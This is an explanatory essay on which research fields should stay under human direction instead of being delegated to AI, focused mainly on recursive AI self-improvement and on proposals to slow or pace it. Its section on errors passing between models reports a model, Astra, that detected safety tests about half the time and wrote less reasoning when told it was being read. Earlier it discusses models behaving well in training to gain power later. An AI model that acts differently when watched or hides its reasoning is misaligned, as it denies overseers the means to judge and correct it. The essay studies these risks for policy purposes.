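People have to approve an AI system's actions in advance when errors can be detected only through the damage they cause, because someone monitoring the system would stop it too late. A large geoengineering trial would meet this criterion, because a flaw in the climate model might appear only in the following year's harvests. Formal mathematics would not, since a proof checker can find a false step before anyone relies on the theorem.

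But people directed Castle Bravo from beginning to end. Human approval doesn't catch a mistake that all the human experts share, and an AI system that had modelled both forms of lithium would have helped more than another person's approval. This criterion is a reason for people to approve the risky step, but not a reason to keep AI out of the analysis that precedes it.

### Work that changes whoever does or checks it

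A mistake in a method for training AI can impair the systems that run and judge the next experiment, while a mistake about battery electrolytes does not change the systems doing the research. If the training mistake does carry over, the next round of research is done less well and checked less reliably, and the decline may go unnoticed.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why human checks on AI may fail. Developers have relied on people to notice bad behaviour in a model and train against it, which works less well as models become better than people at the tasks being checked. A model with goals of its own might also behave well during training because it expects to gain power later. Rapid growth in AI research would make checking harder still. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if current trends continued until AI contributed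 as much research effort as people do, AI's contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, whereas total research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year.

Heidari and Mohseni argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that confirming an AI system's reliability requires a check that does not depend entirely on that system. Research on AI training methods threatens that check, and proposals to restrict self-improving AI rely heavily on this concern. Most work in astronomy and materials science does not raise it.

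But research on detecting deception in AI systems also changes the checks, and slowing it would leave people with worse ones. Read loosely, the criterion would even cover statistics and science teaching, since both change how researchers think. It works better if it covers only research whose errors could weaken the checks that would catch them.

### Concentration of power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI systems loyal to one person could remove this limit by running the army, the police and the civil service. A company at the technological frontier might also build an automated force. A small group that took control this way could block any attempt to undo the takeover. A more capable AI system built later would not help, because the same group would control it.

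This is a reason to reserve research on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but not the breeding of hardier wheat whose seed any farmer can save and replant.

Yet human direction is no safeguard here if the wrong people are in charge. An aspiring dictator would want an automated army that obeys its commander perfectly, and such an army is under human direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems might refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. A system that refused such orders could protect the public better than one that always obeyed. To satisfy this criterion, a reserved field would need several independent groups of people who answer to the public and can block one another.

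### Deep disagreement about values

Some decisions in research depend on questions that no experiment can settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss whether AI systems could deserve legal rights. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious. If each running copy of a system had a vote, power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. They also consider preference-shaping technology, which parents might use to make their children permanently unable to question a religious belief.

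The case for leaving such choices to people follows from Philip Kitcher's view that the people affected decide which questions matter. It is stronger where one group could make its own values permanent, because later generations would have no chance to object. Human embryo editing meets this criterion, but measuring a particle's mass does not, even when physicists disagree about the result.

Intense disagreement can be misleading, though, because some of it is about money. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Many sincere disagreements are about how to use a finding, not about the laboratory work. People who disagree about choosing embryos for intelligence may agree entirely about how to sequence a genome. In such cases, humans need only choose the goals and decide on the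 uses, while an AI system does the sequencing.

### Losing the ability to take the work back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a sudden disaster or a hostile AI system. Economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot function without human work, and partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. If AI replaced most of that work, both kinds of influence would weaken. For instance, a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content.

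Competition would speed this up, since firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. People who expect AI to take over a skill are also less likely to learn or teach it, so by the time AI does take over, there may be no alternative to it. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, and mention research only as an area where similar arguments could apply. Applied to research, their account gives a reason to reserve fields with long apprenticeships, such as nuclear safety engineering, where a country that lost its experts would need many years to train more. That reason doesn't apply to sorting galaxy images, which a new team could learn from a manual in weeks.

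*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that these gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to recover skills they had neglected. The criterion also does not reliably distinguish valuable skills from obsolete ones. Nobody suffers, for example, because engineers no longer calculate logarithms by hand. Since people's skills are likely to decline in any field they leave to AI, using this criterion alone could reserve almost every field.

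Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, but they expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the work that a limit prevents, the greater the incentive to evade it, and countries that refused the limits might become the most powerful. If the only worry is that people will lose skills, paying for a few human-led teams in each field might preserve enough skill at much lower cost than reserving the field.

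### A comparison of expected costs

None of these criteria says how much delay is worth accepting. A simple calculation helps to answer that. Let *p*<sub>AI</sub> be the chance of disaster if people delegate the field to AI, and *p*<sub>H</sub> the chance if they keep directing it. Let *L* be the loss from a disaster and *C* the cost of slower research. Reserving the field pays when

(*p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>H</sub>) × *L* > *C*

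Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and slower research would lead to 2,000 deaths by delaying treatments. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Chance if delegated | Chance under human direction | Expected deaths avoided by reserving | Deaths from delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs much more often than people | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3,000 | 2,000 | Reserve |
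| AI errs slightly more often | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2,000 | Delegate |
| AI errs less often | 0.1% | 0.2% | −1,000 | 2,000 | Delegate |

When AI errs less often than people, reserving the field leads to 3,000 more expected deaths, 1,000 from extra disasters and 2,000 from delay. Reserving it also increases expected deaths in the middle row, even though AI is more dangerous than people there. It reduces them only when AI's error rate exceeds people's by more than 0.2 percentage points.

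A larger potential disaster strengthens the case for whichever side errs less, so it doesn't always justify human direction. If the disaster would kill 100 million people, an error rate only 0.002 percentage points lower for people would justify reserving the field. With the error rates in the last row, though, reserving it would lead to 102,000 more expected deaths.

The calculation's main weakness is that nobody can measure differences as small as 0.002 points. Disasters of this size are too rare to give a failure rate for people, let alone for an AI system released last month. Performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide, because the errors that matter may occur only in unusual conditions. Errors may also be correlated, since a thousand laboratories using one AI system could all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas a thousand human teams would probably make different ones.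 On the other hand, people who take good advice from AI might do better than people or AI alone, which would lower *p*<sub>H</sub>.

### Why irreversibility makes waiting valuable

A society has a further reason to hold back when the error rates are unknown but researchers could learn more about them. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its costs are uncertain. They showed that decision-makers who expect to learn more should count the lost chance to change course against developing now, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

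Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delegating a field to AI has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits of 10 and a 10 percent chance of causing permanent harm of 80. The expected benefit is 9 and the expected harm is 8, so delegating today seems slightly better than never delegating. Now suppose a two-year study would show whether delegation is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 8. A society that waited would delegate only if the study found it safe, so its expected gain would be 90 percent of 8, or 7.2, compared with 1 from delegating immediately.

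If people could undo the harm at a cost of 5, delegating immediately would be worth 9 minus 0.5, or 8.5, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also have no value if nobody would learn anything from the study. A temporary reservation therefore needs a plan for testing AI systems in the field and a date for reviewing the results.

Rivals can destroy option value too. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first.

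Some decisions can't wait until AI is wise enough to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave many problems to more capable systems. There is little point in spending heavily on a search for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But some problems, including attempts to seize power, may arrive before AI can help with them. In other cases, the opportunity to act will close first. The United States and China might agree today to share the benefits of advanced AI because neither knows which will lead. After one had won, it would have little reason to agree. Early decisions also affect who gets to use the most capable systems and what advice those systems give.

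Waiting preserves some choices and destroys others. An agreement not to send probes beyond the solar system would give people time to work out how to govern space. But putting off rules about who may control automated armies could leave nobody able to write them.

### Slowing some research and speeding up other research

Delaying research can allow disasters that the research would have prevented. Bostrom accounts for this in his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people eventually invent them all. Sandberg observes that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas enormous epidemics.

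*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turns the principle into a method for funders and regulators, who would delay technologies that raise a risk and favour three kinds that lower it. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology's effects, and substitutes replace it. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the approach under a new name.

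The method requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the method as one source of policy options to weigh with others. Foresight is the harder requirement. By the time people understand a technology well, they have usually lost their best chance to influence it, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma.

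Reserving a field also changes the order in which technologies arrive, because research that has to wait for people falls behind research that AI can do alone. If a government reserved all of virology, it would slow the detection of outbreaks along with the engineering of dangerous viruses. It would do better to reserve the engineering and leave detection open, but that may not be possible if the same facts serve both purposes.

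### Five fields compared

The ratings below are illustrative judgements about how strongly each criterion applies. An expert in any of these fields could reasonably change several of them.

| Criterion | Protein structure prediction | Battery materials | Pathogen research | AI training methods | Persuasion research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, irreversible harm | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |
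| Errors invisible until they take effect | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Changes to those who do or check the work | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
| Concentration of power | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Disagreement about values | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Loss of human ability | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Plausible treatment | Delegate | Delegate | Reserve the most dangerous work | Reserve the most consequential work | Reserve goals, trials on people and uses |

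Protein structure prediction scores low mostly because a wrong prediction is only a wrong description of a molecule. Biologists can check it by experiment before they rely on it. Battery researchers can likewise test a cell many times before they sell it. The score for protein structure prediction would rise if someone connected the predictions to a system that designed and made toxins.

Persuasion research is the least obvious case. It scores high in the third row because it can change people, including those who are supposed to approve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply fluent arguments for almost any falsehood, each aimed at a particular listener. But they also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. The same knowledge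 can help people reason or help someone manipulate them, so the decision about how to use it matters more than who ran the analysis.

### Is one criterion enough?

If meeting any one criterion were enough, a society would reserve most of science, because people could lose their skills in almost any field that AI took over. If a field had to meet all six, only AI training methods would come close to qualifying. Pathogen research wouldn't qualify because a virus doesn't alter the systems that study it, which would be an absurd reason to delegate it.

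The criteria support different parts of human direction, so it makes more sense to apply each one only to the part it supports. The risk of severe and irreversible harm can be enough to justify reserving a field, if people are likely to direct it more safely than AI or if waiting would show whether they can. The case is much stronger if errors are also hard to see or weaken the checks against them, because they are then unlikely to be corrected. If a field could concentrate power, several independent groups should be in charge of it. Disagreement about values is a reason to leave goals and uses to people, but it has little bearing on who should run the experiments. A loss of human skill can justify paying for training while still allowing delegation to AI.

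Different criteria can also support opposite policies for the same field. To reduce the risk from engineered pathogens, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should make DNA for everyone else. To stop power from concentrating, MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to the most capable AI, though they would still withhold particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon. That exception works when the dangerous knowledge is narrow, but it works badly for AI training methods, where the knowledge that makes a system dangerous may be the same knowledge that makes it useful. Restricting that research to a few laboratories would make it easier to monitor but would give those laboratories enormous power, while opening it to everyone would reverse both effects.

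## Should research that builds better AI be reserved?

AI research is the field people most often propose restricting. Scientists, employees of AI companies, the UN human rights chief and members of the US Congress have asked for limits on using AI to build better AI. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build better ones. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

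### How errors pass from one model to the next

*When AI Builds Itself* describes recursive self-improvement as "a channel for error", whereas most coverage is about speed. An AI system that helps to build its successor may write the training code, choose the training examples, grade the successor's answers and analyse its test results. If the system is slightly biased towards answers that sound confident, it gives them higher grades and the successor learns to produce them. The successor then grades the next model with a stronger bias. A bias that grew by 20 percent with each generation would be about two and a half times as strong after five generations, while one that shrank by 20 percent each time would fall to about a third of its original strength.

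So the loop can correct errors as well as spread them, and a more capable model may detect flaws that its predecessor missed. Which of these happens depends largely on the checks between generations, which AI research also changes. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes safety tests in which Astra, an OpenAI model, detected about half the time that it was being tested. Developers also read a model's chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less of it when testers told it that someone was reading. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if a model can detect that people are watching. If such models also designed the tests for their successors, developers would lose the independent check that Heidari and Mohseni ask for, unless people still understood the work well enough to provide one.

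AI companies accept that the risk exists. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose safety policies cover autonomous AI improvement. Google DeepMind's policy stresses misuse more than inherited error. It warns that someone could use a model that speeds up AI research to build or spread other powerful models unsafely.

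### How much of AI research has AI taken over?

By the companies' own measurements, AI does a fast-growing share of the work while people remain in charge. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" refers to AL4, the level on Anthropic's scale at which Claude leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any mistakes they make in judging research affect the figure.

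In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

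METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a more independent estimate on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

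The estimate relies on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on the index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

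METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Most of that came from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

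Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public must take METR's judgement largely on trust.

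Anthropic also has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

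She may be right, but METR's estimate is too close to the threshold to settle the matter. Its confidence interval extends below a doubling, and it covers well-defined tasks, while the threshold applies to capabilities overall. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

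### Agents that gave up too early

Benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear answers, but much of AI research has none. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can do this kind of research. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. It then gave AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars in computing and model credits, and six days to produce a paper. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

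The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the findings instead of trying something new. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although the instructions had encouraged them to spend the credits.

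Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known to be sceptical of self-improvement, and says it recruited collaborators who disagreed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

The experiment fits METR's findings fairly well. AI can speed up a company's research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people decide which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them. On this evidence, people still direct AI research at the leading companies because their judgement is worth paying for. No law requires this, and a company could hand these decisions to an agent as soon as the agent's judgement seemed good enough.

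### What each proposal would restrict

In March 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Requiring assistance is stricter than requiring approval alone, because a single approval could authorise a year of automated research, while an assistance requirement means the system cannot complete the work without human help.

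In 2026, employees of AI companies made a more cautious request. More than 1,300 people from every leading US developer signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or internationally. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for immediate restrictions, and did not specify who would decide to use that ability.

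On 14 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. AI Safety Connect and other civil society groups issued a statement on recursive self-improvement on 24 September. By 28 September, several heads of state had published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the heads of state's call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He credited the leaders with recognising that companies cannot manage the risks alone and with asking for an international institution to govern AI, but he considered this only a first step. Like Türk, he also wanted countries to press companies for immediate limits.

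*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the planned Human Control Over AI Act, which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, summarized for CNBC in September. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models, as well as any model that, without human involvement, rewrites its basic goals or the controls people use to contain it and shut it down. The ban would lift only once the government had put safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. This would move the decision from company managers to public officials. The bill's reach would depend heavily on how it defined self-improvement. A narrow definition might cover nothing that companies do today, while a broad one might cover every engineer at Anthropic who uses Claude to write training code.

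Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for progressively stricter rules over the year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks including automated research and development. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: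 risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. Under the pacing principle, authorities could also stop the training or use of extremely capable models that did not meet safety standards. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

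| Proposal | What it restricts | What people would have to do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | AI systems copying or improving themselves | Approve the work and take part in it | No end date |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Develop tools for slowing automated AI development | No period given |
| Türk's request | Companies' use of recursive self-improvement | Do the safety research first | Until it is safe |
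| Khanna's bill | Models that improve themselves or alter their own controls | Write safeguards; an agency approves the activity | Until both are done |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI, and advanced AI development in general | Pass comprehensive regulation | Permanent ban; temporary pause |
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Wait | 60 to 90 days per model |
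| Anthropic's own rule | The same | Wait | 14 days per model |

### What a waiting period would achieve

A waiting period limits how many times a year the loop can repeat. If every new model had to wait 14 days before working on its successor, there could be at most about 26 rounds a year, even if training took no time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the maximum would be four to six.

The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Under the 60 to 90 day rule, the July model could not have contributed to capability research until September or October, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least one successor. With a 14-day wait, it could have started by mid-August at the latest. Older models could have kept working during either wait, so a wait removes only the extra speed the newest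 model would add.

Critics consider this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under Amodei's proposed law would total about 12 to 18 months, giving regulators some time to respond. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

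Amodei presents the 14-day waiting period as a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that he thinks even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, a delay of at least six weeks, or three times the waiting period.

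A waiting period is also not human direction, because nobody has to approve anything when it ends. Its value depends on what people do during it and whether somebody can extend it if the tests go badly. Amodei's pacing principle would give authorities that power, but Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone could use it well. As Common Dreams reports, they argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so judging models one by one could give companies a stamp of approval without changing what they do.

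### Ordinary development or self-improvement?

AI developers have long used AI to improve AI, as Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, emphasises in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post written in a personal capacity. He distinguishes strong recursion from weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production. He supports laws and norms worldwide to keep people in practical control of AI development, and thinks it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no oversight. But he thinks the public debate has moved far beyond this fairly narrow risk, to suspicion of any use of AI to improve AI.

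The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has a project on where ordinary AI development ends. The project's leader, Krystal Jackson, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be safe in one and dangerous in another. An engineer might use a model to fix errors in a program, but that model could also propose changes to its successor's training, start the training run and grade the outcome, with nobody checking until the end.

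The Institute for Security and Technology wants to turn this distinction into rules that developers can follow. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds and set out how developers should monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour, and whom they should alert. When the institute announced the project, it noted that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. A law like Khanna's would need metrics for recursive self-improvement, but these did not exist as of June 2026, according to the institute's comments on proposals for federal AI rules (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

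Researchers in China have proposed a scale rather than the threshold the institute is looking for. Their paper, posted in September 2026 and not peer-reviewed, sorts AI systems into five levels of self-improvement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them. Eventually they make "meta-improvements", or improvements to the way they improve themselves.

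The scale shows when people would stop directing the research. When a system decides which of its weaknesses to fix, it has chosen the goal, and people who only watch it are overseeing the research without directing it. A rule that reserved AI research for human direction would therefore have to keep systems from reaching the middle or upper levels unless people decided the goals, even if engineers could still switch everything off.

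But a system's level of autonomy doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Live Science describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it used its results to change its approach to the next experiments. That is fairly autonomous, yet it improved the model only modestly. A less autonomous system at a leading company, with far more computing power, could do much more harm. Regulators who used the scale would therefore also need to consider how capable the resulting model was likely to be.

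The scale has no obvious place for a legal line, either. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an identifiable last model built by humans. The paper also says that scientists would need a reliable way to tell whether a system was really improving or just exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

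### Is the feedback loop strong enough to matter?

Some writers expect recursive self-improvement to be slow, so they doubt that it needs special rules. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith, summarises their case. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process and that each gain in capability would speed up research by less than the last. He also argued that faster progress would require exponentially more money and computing power, and he saw no acceleration yet. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the one before, and concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

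The dispute is about whether the speed of research grows faster than the amount of research each improvement requires. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop. If each generation doubles the speed of research, but each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next generation arrives in 9 months and the one after in less than 7, which leads towards an explosion until something else runs out. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each improvement takes twice as much, the wait grows to 16 months and then to 21, and progress slows down.

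Something else may well run out. Kirgis and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the work gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI makes half of the research a hundred times as fast, the research as a whole goes only 1.98 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work by that much, the whole goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99 percent it goes about 50 times as fast. Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, could also explain how Anthropic's employees could feel 12 times as productive while the company improves its models only twice as fast. Both could be true if AI made about 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, names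 some parts that would be hard to speed up. He told Live Science that no system can keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

METR's findings counter Naam's point that progress has not accelerated, at least for one company and one kind of task. They are less relevant to his other arguments, because one year of faster progress cannot show whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also cites, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years.

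There would still be a case for human direction even if the loop were weak. Errors can pass from one model to the next however long each generation takes, though a slow loop gives people more time to find them. And if full automation would add little speed, a company would lose little by keeping people in charge. Restrictions would slow research most if the loop were strong, when the danger would also be greatest. But this argument supports only narrow rules, because a broad ban on using AI in AI research would take away tools that engineers already depend on and hamper research whether the loop was weak or strong.

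### Would rivals gain?

A company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. 80,000 Hours describes how each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that it would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

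This is a good argument for making the rules mandatory. A law binding every American developer would let each wait without falling behind the others. Amodei makes a related point by comparing AI with aviation and medicines, where one careless company can endanger the public even if the rest are careful.

A national law would not bind China, and Amodei rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He would combine the speed limit with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and does not find the objection very strong. Khanna's bill would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements with China, and Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify such agreements.

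These replies become weaker as the delay gets longer. A country that is a year ahead can wait 90 days once and still lead. But if it would otherwise produce a new generation of models every few months and waited 90 days for each one, a rival with no such rule could catch up in a few generations. A country can therefore start a short speed limit without China, but a permanent requirement for human approval would be hard to maintain unless China adopted something similar.

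### Would safety and medicine suffer too?

Restricting AI research could slow down work on AI safety, because the people doing it use the same models as everyone else and work faster with better ones. Anthropic says it used its own AI systems to find more than 18,000 security problems in its internal networks, which is the kind of work a waiting period should encourage.

Amodei's exemption is meant to solve this, and Anthropic's 14-day rule already excludes safety work. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to security, alignment and oversight, and plans to move over a hundred more. But an exemption creates an incentive to describe ordinary research as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and easier to sell.

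Delay would also do harm outside AI. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warn against treating a slowdown lightly because advances in AI could bring new cures. Ball fears that policies aimed at AI self-improvement will end up banning progress in fields such as biomedicine. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, but Amodei still argues for slowing down.

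80,000 Hours replies that a limit on building more powerful AI would leave existing models in use, and that these alone could transform medicine and science. A hospital or a drug company could keep using Claude while Anthropic waited to apply a newer model to its own research. The limit would therefore do less harm than it first appears, but some patients would still have to wait for discoveries that only newer models could make. Reserving AI research delays every field that would have used the better models, so it affects many more fields than reserving virology or embryo editing would.

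### Can a limit pass in Washington?

President Trump has shown little interest in limits. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reports that he dismissed the dangers Amodei and others had described, saying they "won't happen", and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says a law is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but that Trump can veto it.

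White House opposition makes a federal limit unlikely soon, but it doesn't show that one would be unwise. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so states would not have to wait for Congress. The White House has also supported some voluntary measures, including steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

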